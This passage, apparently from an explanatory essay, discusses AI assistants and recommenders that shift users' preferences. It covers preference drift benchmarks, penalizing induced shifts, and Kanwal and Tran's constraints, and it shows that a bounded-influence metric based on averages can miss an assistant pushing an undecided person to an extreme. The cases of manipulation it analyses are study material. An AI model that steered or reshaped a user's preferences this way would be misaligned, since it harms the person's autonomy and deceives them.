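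Fixing the target in this way does little harm over a single booking, but the target goes out of date in a longer relationship. *HorizonBench* (2026), a test of whether assistants keep up with changing preferences, gives its simulated users a 15% chance of changing their preferences at each life event, based on a 13-week survey of 160 people before and after events in their lives. If the events are independent, a user would have a 56% chance of changing preferences at least once over five events. A designer could reset $s_0$ at the start of each conversation, but small shifts could then accumulate from one conversation to the next. Carroll and colleagues warn that asking again may not help someone who has already been influenced, because that person may sincerely ask for more of the same influence.

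Another approach allows preferences to change but limits the system's influence on them. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) describes how to train a model on records of past behaviour to predict how a new recommender would change its users' preferences. A designer can then penalize changes outside a range of "safe shifts", such as the changes that would have happened without the recommender. The tests used simulated users.

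Kanwal and Tran propose five constraints on any system that influences people:

- *inner coherence*: it should not set a person's short-term wants against their long-term values
- *reflective endorsement*: the person should approve, looking back
- *bounded influence*: it should not change preferences too much or too fast
- *epistemic integrity*: it should not make the person's factual errors worse
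- *empowerment under uncertainty*: the less sure it is of what the person wants, the more it should keep their options open.

Epistemic integrity would rule out the assistant's leading question if it isn't true that everyone else likes the morning. Reflective endorsement has the same weakness as the final notion in the table, since a system could meet it by changing the person who looks back. It therefore relies on bounded influence, which compares the average preference under the system's policy, $\pi$, with the average under a baseline policy, $\pi_0$:

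$$\Delta_t = d\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\theta_t],\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\big)$$

Here $\theta_t$ is the person's preferences at time $t$ and $d$ is a measure of distance. One limit applies to $\Delta_t$ at each step and another to its total.

Comparing average preferences can miss an assistant's influence. Suppose preferences run from −1 for the evening to 1 for the morning, and an undecided principal would stay at 0 under the baseline. If an assistant presses the principal to commit and is equally likely to move them to either end, the average remains 0. The formula therefore gives an influence of zero, even though the assistant has pushed the principal as far as the scale allows. Averaging the distance each person moves would detect this influence.

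Kanwal and Tran leave the limits and the baseline for others to choose. They suggest that a teaching system might use a human tutor as its baseline, since students expect a tutor to change them. They also accept that a baseline of no intervention is wrong for someone whose preferences come from addiction, because leaving that person alone may do more harm than influencing them.
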